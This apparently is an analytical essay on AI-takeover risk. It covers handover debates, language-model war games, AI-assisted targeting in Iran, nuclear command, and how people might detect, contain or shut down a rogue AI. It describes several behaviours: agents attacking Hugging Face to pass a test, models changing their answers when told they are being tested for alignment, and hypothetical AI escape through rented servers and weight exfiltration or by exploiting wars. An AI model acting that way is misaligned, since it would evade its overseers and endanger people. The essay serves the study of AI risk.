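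Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his full reply. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination, whether to autocrats or to AI.

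He then distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks can save many lives, but he would consider limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI, and on uses that destroy jobs faster than people can adapt. He also urged caution in using AI for alignment research, because people may be unable to trust its work. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Axios stood by its report, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman sided with Amodei against the slogans.

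Amodei's distinction is real, since a car that chooses its own route doesn't set the speed limit. But much of government consists of specific tasks, such as checking tax returns, forecasting inflation, ranking asylum claims and drafting bills. A state that automated all of them would have handed over most of its work without ever choosing to be governed by AI. The process in *Gradual Disempowerment* could therefore go a long way without anybody crossing Amodei's line. A more useful test would be who sets an AI's objectives, and whether those people can still check its work and overrule it. Amodei's proposed limit on AI building AI follows this reasoning, because he fears that people could lose control of the results. Yet his company told investors that each Claude model speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

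OpenAI's proposal would limit how much more intelligent than people an AI may become, and developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improve. The main measure of intelligence would be perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, used together with other tests. Such a limit might keep AI within reach of human understanding, but it wouldn't stop people from giving too much authority to a system under the limit.

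In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the companies reject a handover but that none of them can explain how people would stay in charge of a superintelligence. He sums up their position as "The Plan is No Plan." The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using well-behaved AI to monitor other AI and stay ahead of it. That would also require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

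### Cal Newport's case against the AI companies

Cal Newport directs the charge of arrogance at the people who expect superintelligence. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* responds to the warnings from Anthropic employees in September 2026. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to do it or whether it is possible. If it is possible, he says, it will take many important innovations besides larger language models. The companies answer that their models will work out the rest by improving themselves, but he considers this an idea from the 1960s that lets them avoid the technical details.

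He still thinks pursuing superintelligence is dangerous, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames this attitude for the Hugging Face attack, and compares OpenAI's test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He expects more damage from hacking, but no catastrophe.

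Newport thinks all of this is avoidable. AI systems that predict how proteins fold or play games have little to do with language models, so slowing down two companies would not stop progress in AI as a whole. Even language models could improve steadily if their developers concentrated on useful products and followed ordinary safety rules. But he thinks the companies are too committed to their vision to do this by themselves, so he wants somebody to intervene.

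The events of 2026 are strong evidence against his claim that superintelligence is out of reach. *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, asks whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases can break down. In November, Anthropic made a breakthrough on another mathematics problem, which Mills calls a "Holy Grail", and this prompted Wang's warning about a handover. Appealing to self-improvement is also no longer just a way to avoid technical details, since METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research.

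None of this is superintelligence, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because answers are easy to check. Something important may still be missing, but Newport doesn't identify it in his essay, so it is hard to know what evidence would change his mind. His confidence that many innovations are still needed looks much less justified than it would have a year or two earlier.

Newport's complaint about recklessness doesn't depend on that claim. If the claim is wrong, the complaint becomes more serious, because careless companies would then be close to building something that could do far more harm than a hacking test. But he exaggerates when he calls them incapable of reform. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes.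 OpenAI paused its most advanced training the same month. Slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would also have a bigger downside than Newport implies, because they produced some of the year's most important scientific results.

In The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus offers a psychological explanation for predictions of doom. He thinks nerds enjoy imagining intelligence as a power that nothing can obstruct because other people constantly obstruct theirs. He may be right about the appeal, but a flattering belief can still be true, and the belief that no machine could ever outwit humanity is just as flattering.

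Arrogance can explain why people who were able to stop an AI might fail to do so, but it isn't evidence that the AI would have the means or the motive to win. An overconfident society would be overpowered only if the AI had both, and a strong enough AI could overpower a careful society too. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a hostile AI, but it does require AI that does people's work well enough for their institutions to run without them.

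## Collapse in war

Companies and civil services would probably need years to hand most of their decisions to AI, but an army under attack might do it in weeks. The fighting could also destroy the institutions people would need to take those decisions back. Popular accounts of this danger tend to conflate three scenarios. In one, AI helps start a war that no government wanted. In another, governments at war give AI control of their weapons and much of their military command. In the last, an AI with aims of its own exploits or provokes human conflict so that it never faces a united enemy.

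| Story | Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted war | Governments rely on AI for warnings, advice or speed | Human choice |
| Unwanted war | The AI is wrong, or automated systems on both sides react to each other | Technical error |
| Unwanted war | Nobody corrects the mistake in time | Human error |
| Wartime handover | Governments think AI helps them win, and their enemies copy them | Human choice |
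| Wartime handover | They drop their checks on it and don't restore them | Human error |
| Wartime handover | AI systems use their new authority against people | AI motives |
| Divided enemy | An AI wants power and treats human conflict as a way to get it | AI motives |
| Divided enemy | It can deceive one side or make itself indispensable | AI ability |
| Divided enemy | The two sides don't unite against it in time | Human error |

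An unwanted war could happen without a hostile AI. The scenario in which militaries hand control to AI during a war requires a hostile AI only at the last step. Even without that step, the handover could leave a government with an army that no longer depends on human soldiers.

### Two false alarms

Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe may pose greater risks than a government letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired air force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Even if only the president can order a launch, a false warning may lead the president to order one, and computers much simpler than today's have produced such warnings.

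On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

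On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing, although it was too early for radar to detect a real attack. The satellites had picked up sunlight on high clouds, which the system misidentified as rocket exhaust. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

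The American officers looked for independent evidence, which software could also do. Petrov asked whether the attack made sense, which required some idea of how a nuclear war would probably begin. His distrust of the machine also helped. An officer who had seen an AI get thousands of warnings right might well believe the next one, because of automation bias.

Neither alarm left much time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15 minutes. Detecting the launch, checking it and reaching the leader take up much of that time. Good AI could give leaders longer to decide by ruling out false alarms sooner, but AI could also let one side strike so fast that the other felt it had to decide before checking the warning.

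Two alarms in which officers stayed calm don't show that people are reliable. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. No AI was involved. The case for keeping people involved is that they make different mistakes from the machine's, which helps only if they have the time and confidence to disagree with it.

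### War games with language models

American security agencies have begun to use language models, and developers are working on versions that would suggest actions to senior officials. Researchers have therefore put models in charge of countries in simulated crises to see what they choose.

The experiment that made the subject famous is now mostly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight countries in a 14-day crisis. Each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, ten times in each of three starting situations. Every model escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, was the worst.

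Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of this game with a small model that had little safety training. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. Ten runs of each version of one small model are weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. Prompting can presumably also make a model more aggressive.

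In the best-known recent simulation, run by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes made a nuclear action more severe than the model had chosen.

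At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Strategic weapons are aimed at the enemy's homeland. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
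| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, however badly it was losing. When one side threatened or launched a nuclear attack, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

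GPT-5.2's behavior varied most across scenarios. It was cautious and lost every game to the other models when there was no deadline, but with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, but testing only without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was.

The rules explain part of this behaviour. Each turn, the side that had taken the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough gain won the game. Civilian deaths didn't affect who won. Some scenarios also included a warning to a leader that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated was therefore often just playing the game well. Payne had no human players for comparison, but Proud Prophet, a secret American war game played by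 people in 1983, also ended in a full nuclear exchange.

Payne had found nearly the opposite about six months earlier. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), he gave models geopolitical scenarios, including a border dispute and a trade dispute, and they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. He thought the language of diplomacy prompted them to behave like responsible statesmen. Both results can be right if a model's choices in a crisis depend mainly on how the crisis is described.

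A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate in three models.

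No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers. That is far below Payne's 95%, but his figure is for whole games. A 1.9% chance at each decision becomes about 32% over 20 independent decisions, so a rare choice can still be dangerous in a long crisis. The models' five answers to the same question all agreed in only 43% of cases, so an official who asked twice could easily have received different advice.

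Wording unrelated to a crisis can change a model's advice about it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and collected 12,800 answers. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mostly because the chance of success had less effect than before, as the effect of civilian deaths did not consistently grow. An army that told a model it was being tested might therefore buy one that gave quite different advice in use.

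*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. The models were playing a board game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching was always the best move. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but they all took part when it was presented as a move in the game.

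### Comparing models with experts

A government needs to know whether AI advises worse than its present advisers. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis scenario near Taiwan to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, which each simulated 80 team games. Over two rounds, players could recommend any of 21 actions to the American president.

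GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let an AI weapon choose targets. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was avoiding escalation.

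The models were worst at simulating disagreement. Their imaginary teams chose much the same actions whether the members were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", and the researchers described the teams' discussions as having a "farcical harmony". A government that replaced its advisers with such a system would lose the people most likely to object. These models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones.

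Such games can show that a model's advice is unstable or changes under pressure, but not how likely a real command system is to start a war. The researchers usually made the model the leader. In a real command system, a model would more likely summarise reports for an officer, who passes a recommendation to other people. Real leaders can also wait, call the enemy or invent an option that isn't on a list. The games leave out real dangers too, such as false data, hacked sensors and staff who are afraid to contradict a system their commander likes.

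### Targeting at speed in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 offers better evidence of what happens to human control in practice. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers choose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to O'Connor, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month.

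One of the first day's targets was a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. The building had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as one. An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the analyst's note was in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

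People missed other chances to catch the mistake. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report that the targeting systems flagged some records as out of date, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway for "expediency". The government had also cut about 90% of the Pentagon's programme for preventing civilian harm. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied on Maven to spot outdated intelligence. Palantir responded that it isn't responsible for the underlying data.

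The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, and nothing public shows that AI chose the school or decided to attack it. Commanders kept the final authority. But the case still fits the handover story fairly well, because their authority meant little if they assumed that somebody or something else had checked the facts. Checking was possible even at that pace, since 125 analysts spending an hour on each target could have reviewed 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. After the attack, Palantir built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers might miss, so AI may also help prevent such mistakes.

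The war doesn't clearly support the premise that AI brings victory. By July the American commander had reportedly said his forces had mostly run out of listed targets, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success. But the handover requires only that governments believe AI gives them an advantage. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread robotic weapons through the American forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes him as saying that the pace of war was "changing faster than the process to support it", and he cited Ukraine as the example to learn from.

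There is no public evidence that a military AI has used its authority against its own side. A government that suspected one of doing so in wartime would face a hard choice, because switching it off might mean fighting an automated enemy without it.

### Who decides on nuclear weapons

No nuclear-armed state has admitted giving AI the power to launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of the decision. The Soviet Union came close to automating this decision in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, it would pass authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

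In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it means that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

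Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons but demands less. An officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets without reading it is involved in the decision but has little control over it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Satellites can count missile silos but can't detect whether an officer questioned a recommendation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nobody can yet verify that a model won't recommend catastrophic escalation.

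Wider agreements lack the support of nuclear-armed states. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly called for exclusive human control of nuclear command, but no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. A year later, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, as Head Topics' *UN nuclear ban conference urges human control of weapons* reports.

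The promises are still useful because they make it harder for a general or a contractor to propose an automatic launch system. But they cover only the decision to launch, and Shanahan worries about the information that reaches the person making it.

### A divided enemy

In a war, large parts of humanity regard each other as enemies. An AI that wanted power could offer to help one side, as Cortés did in Mexico, and that side might protect it from the other. Optimists often count eight billion people as one side in a contest with AI, which leaves out this possibility.

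An AI could also try to provoke a war. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a case in which an AI interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government ordered it. The experts were mainly worried about malfunctions and systems that exceed their instructions, but an AI trying to start a war could cause the same crisis deliberately. After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems in July 2026, OpenAI took four more days to link the intrusion to its own agents, even though the two companies had every reason to cooperate. The experts propose a military hotline for such incidents and a rule that only people may start a cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command.

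The premise about ability has some support. In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, then went further than announced in 60–70% of its more severe actions. But it was playing a national leader in a game that allowed bluffing, so this isn't evidence that it was aiming for war. The premise about motives is much weaker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to pass a test, and no known AI has tried to set two countries against each other.

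Rival countries can unite against a common enemy. Britain and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, but they signed an alliance three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. They could see who had attacked, whereas an AI that worked through one government would be harder to unite against, because its victims would blame that country, which would see the AI as a useful weapon. AI systems might also be divided, since rival countries train their own and use them against each other. An AI that secretly helped both sides would have to get past each side's other systems or persuade them to join it.

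### Deterrence, computing and supplies

Two hostile powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949 and neither has used them against the other, which optimists can cite as evidence that deterrence and safeguards have held. This record is good evidence against a very high annual risk of nuclear war, but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1%, which would still be alarming over a century. If the risk had been 5% every year, there would have been only about a 2% chance of getting through these 77 years without a nuclear war. If it had been 1%, the chance would have been about 46%. Payne raises the same worry about survivorship bias. The record also comes from a period when people had to interpret the warnings themselves.

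Another reply is that war makes governments take control of industry. The United States took over its railways in the First World War and stopped civilian car production in the Second. A government at war could seize data centres, cut their foreign connections and decide which models may run, which would hinder a rogue AI renting servers under a false name. These measures would help much less against an AI that the government relied on. Secrecy would keep outside researchers away from the system, and officials would be reluctant to pause it for tests.

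A collapse would also harm AI systems, because they depend on power stations and chip factories that a nuclear war would probably wreck. An AI with long-term aims would therefore have a strong reason to prevent such a war, at least until it could maintain itself. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would deliberately start one, unless the AI misjudged how far the fighting would spread or didn't care about surviving. The objection doesn't apply to a war that nobody intended. An ambitious AI might still benefit from a threat of war, or from a small war far from the data centres.

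For a war to lead to an AI takeover, AI systems must keep working afterwards and control what happens to the survivors. A nuclear exchange that destroyed the electricity grid and most of the world's data centres would be a disaster for humans, but it would not be a takeover, even if a faulty AI system had helped cause it.

They would be more likely to manage that after a war that left one side's industry standing. The United States had more factories at the end of the Second World War than when it entered. If a country won a war in the same condition, with automated forces, intact data centres and a public grateful to the systems that had saved it, an AI would have far better prospects there than in a world in ruins. The country's government might also see little reason to take those systems out of service.

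## Whether people could notice and stop it in time

In all these stories, the AI has time to strengthen its position before people act against it. Optimists think people would act first, and they have a good case. People own the power stations, chip factories and data centres that any AI needs. An AI might pay or deceive thousands of accomplices, but its opponents would vastly outnumber them. Those opponents would also have their own AI systems running on the world's best computers, while an escaped AI would have only the computers it could rent or steal.

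People have limited the damage from runaway software before. In late 2008 a malicious program called Conficker began taking over Windows computers, eventually millions of them. Rival security companies worked with the organisations that manage internet addresses to block the addresses it used to receive orders, and the damage stayed far below what people had feared.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would be constrained by computation, information theory and physics. It could not, for example, send data through a cut cable.

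To use these advantages, people would have to notice that something was wrong, work out who or what was responsible, agree on a response, and carry it out before the AI had spread too far, without sacrificing more than they could bear. A society's response capacity is its ability to do all this when faced with a hostile or runaway AI, and then to recover.

If people had a 90% chance of managing each of the five steps, they would have a 59% chance of managing them all. With an 80% chance at each step, the figure falls to 33%. These calculations assume that the steps are independent and that people get only one attempt. Three independent attempts, each with a 33% chance of success, would give a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people could try again after a failure, which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about.

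### Noticing that something is wrong

Some attacks are easy to notice. Hugging Face, for example, spotted intruders in its systems before it knew whose they were. An AI that hides, or whose actions look like ordinary faults, is harder to notice.

People can also mistake ordinary technical failures for a rogue AI. In November 2026, failures disrupted JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Microsoft and the American aviation regulator, the FAA. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected "SI", meaning superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Mullin also said he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. The FAA's problem turned out to involve installing a router, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a lack of network capacity.

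Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI accidents may become a permanent part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technical systems are so complicated and tightly connected that nobody can foresee how small faults will combine. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

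If agents regularly delete databases and leak files by accident, an agent that does so on purpose will attract less attention. But people also learn what to look for from small accidents, and Jackson thinks the less damaging ones could be a sign that this is happening.

### Robots in Los Angeles

Once people notice an attack, they have to work out who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise on this problem, called "Robot Insurgency". Starting in spring 2025, RAND ran it four times with different players, who took the parts of the senior officials who advise the American president in a national security crisis. Of the 50 players, 7 were current or former senior officials, 10 were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

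In the first turn, a huge cyberattack takes over driverless cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

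All four groups argued about the culprit in the first turn, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had done it, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading, and that help would be hard to ask for while the United States was mobilising against China.

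The players could still agree on some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But these steps would mainly limit the damage, and defeating the attacker required a choice that the players had no sound basis for making.

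Even after the players learned the answer in the second turn, they had no list of the most dangerous machines, which they wanted to shut down, and doubted that the government could organise a shutdown on that scale. A shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that made and ran the machines, some of them abroad. The players also lacked backups for finance, food and health care, and wanted a private channel to Beijing that both governments had set up in advance. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to discuss these problems.

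They also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

RAND wrote the scenario to make players think about a loss of control, so the exercise is not evidence that agents could spread this far. Most of the players were analysts, and none had to prepare. A real government would have more information but would also be much more frightened. The second turn made the players' task easier by giving them the right answer after a week. Real officials might have had to weigh several competing theories while the Chinese government denied everything.

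### Why not just unplug it?

The simplest answer to a rogue AI is to turn it off. Whether that would work depends mainly on where the AI is running.

| Where the AI is running | Who could switch it off | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre | The owner or the electricity company | Somebody has to decide to cut off all the customers who use the site |
| Several data centres belonging to one company | The company | Staff have to shut them all before the AI copies itself elsewhere |
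| Servers rented under false names | The companies that rent them out | They have to work out which customer is the AI |
| Hijacked computers in many countries | Thousands of owners, some of them in hostile states | Most owners don't know, and a surviving copy could start again |

Optimists are right that people could stop an AI housed in one building. Cutting the power would be quick and cause fairly little disruption, and however intelligent the AI was, its chips would stop once the backup supply ran out. But leading models are already past this case, the top row of the table. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT run across multiple data centres. Their owners could still turn them off, but that would stop a service that a great many businesses rely on.

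Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, describes how an AI might reach the third row. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, he imagines a system that contacts a company renting out computing power and arranges to run there. The AI either pays for the service itself or runs without the paying customers' knowledge. "They can't unplug you," he says, because the developer no longer controls the hardware.

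John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the idea of a model that keeps reappearing around the world "completely unrealistic" for now. The most capable current models need massive data centres to run, and few places could host them, so investigators searching for an escaped model could start with a fairly short list of buildings. The AI would also have to get its own weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, out of the developer's computers without setting off an alarm.

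Thickstun's objection would weaken if developers found ways to run equally capable models on much smaller machines. It also depends on the owners of those few buildings knowing what their customers are doing and being willing to tell somebody.

### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of extinction and worked on the robot exercise, addresses the bottom row of the table in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He supposes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens the survival of the American government or of humanity. He then examines three options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

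The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires and circuits. At full strength, the pulse could produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may well have such protection. Nobody can be sure what would break without trying it.

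A single nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take between 50 and 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might respond in kind. The pulses could also wreck electricity grids, which might harm people more than it would harm an AI with shielded robots and stored copies of itself.

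The second option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the main long-distance networks all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a clever AI might set up routes through smaller networks.
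- **Names.** The domain name system translates a name such as a website's into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are American. If they shut these servers down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. An AI could avoid the problem by using the numbers directly.
- **Cables.** Crews could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the places where undersea cables come ashore. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and more than 600 cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest buildings and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would carry on.

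Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise this without the internet, while banks, hospitals and emergency services struggled to work.

The third option is to use other AI against it. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the same computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, and a hunter-killer AI that would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter-killer would have a large advantage because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to compete for each machine.

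An AI built to hunt down a rogue AI would be hard to control. It might be too slow to win if it had to wait for human approval, but without that requirement it might become a second rogue AI. A built-in off switch would help, unless the rogue AI found it first. Vermeer considers AI tools more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative.

He concludes that none of the three is reliable, which does not mean that nothing could stop a rogue AI. He assumes that the AI has already spread or is about to, and that it can survive without human maintainers, which no current system can do. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and joint action by several countries, though he thinks such measures would be better wherever people could identify specific targets.

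Vermeer's pessimism here is about what a government could improvise after safeguards had failed, so it is also compatible with his and Heitzenrater's optimism about practical safeguards that engineers build and test beforehand.

### Could agents take over the internet?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned of something close to Vermeer's starting point. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective". Because AI was improving so much faster than before, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under the hijacker's control). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

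Many security experts disagreed. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei hadn't explained how it could become reality. Sabin (2026) notes in the Axios article *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei seems to be extrapolating from a hacking test run with safeguards off. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on a risk council at OpenAI, blamed the Hugging Face attack on negligence, as Cal Newport did.

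Their most common technical objection is that the internet is too varied. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University explains that it connects billions of devices through millions of routers from different manufacturers, running different software. "There is no central switch to flip," he says, and its designers built it to survive the loss of any part. Vermeer's paper supports him, since the redundancy that would stop a government from turning off the internet would also hinder an AI trying to seize it.

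Variety is a strong defence against an attacker with only one method, but a weaker one against an attacker that can find thousands of different flaws, which AI is increasingly good at. Many organisations also depend on the same few suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

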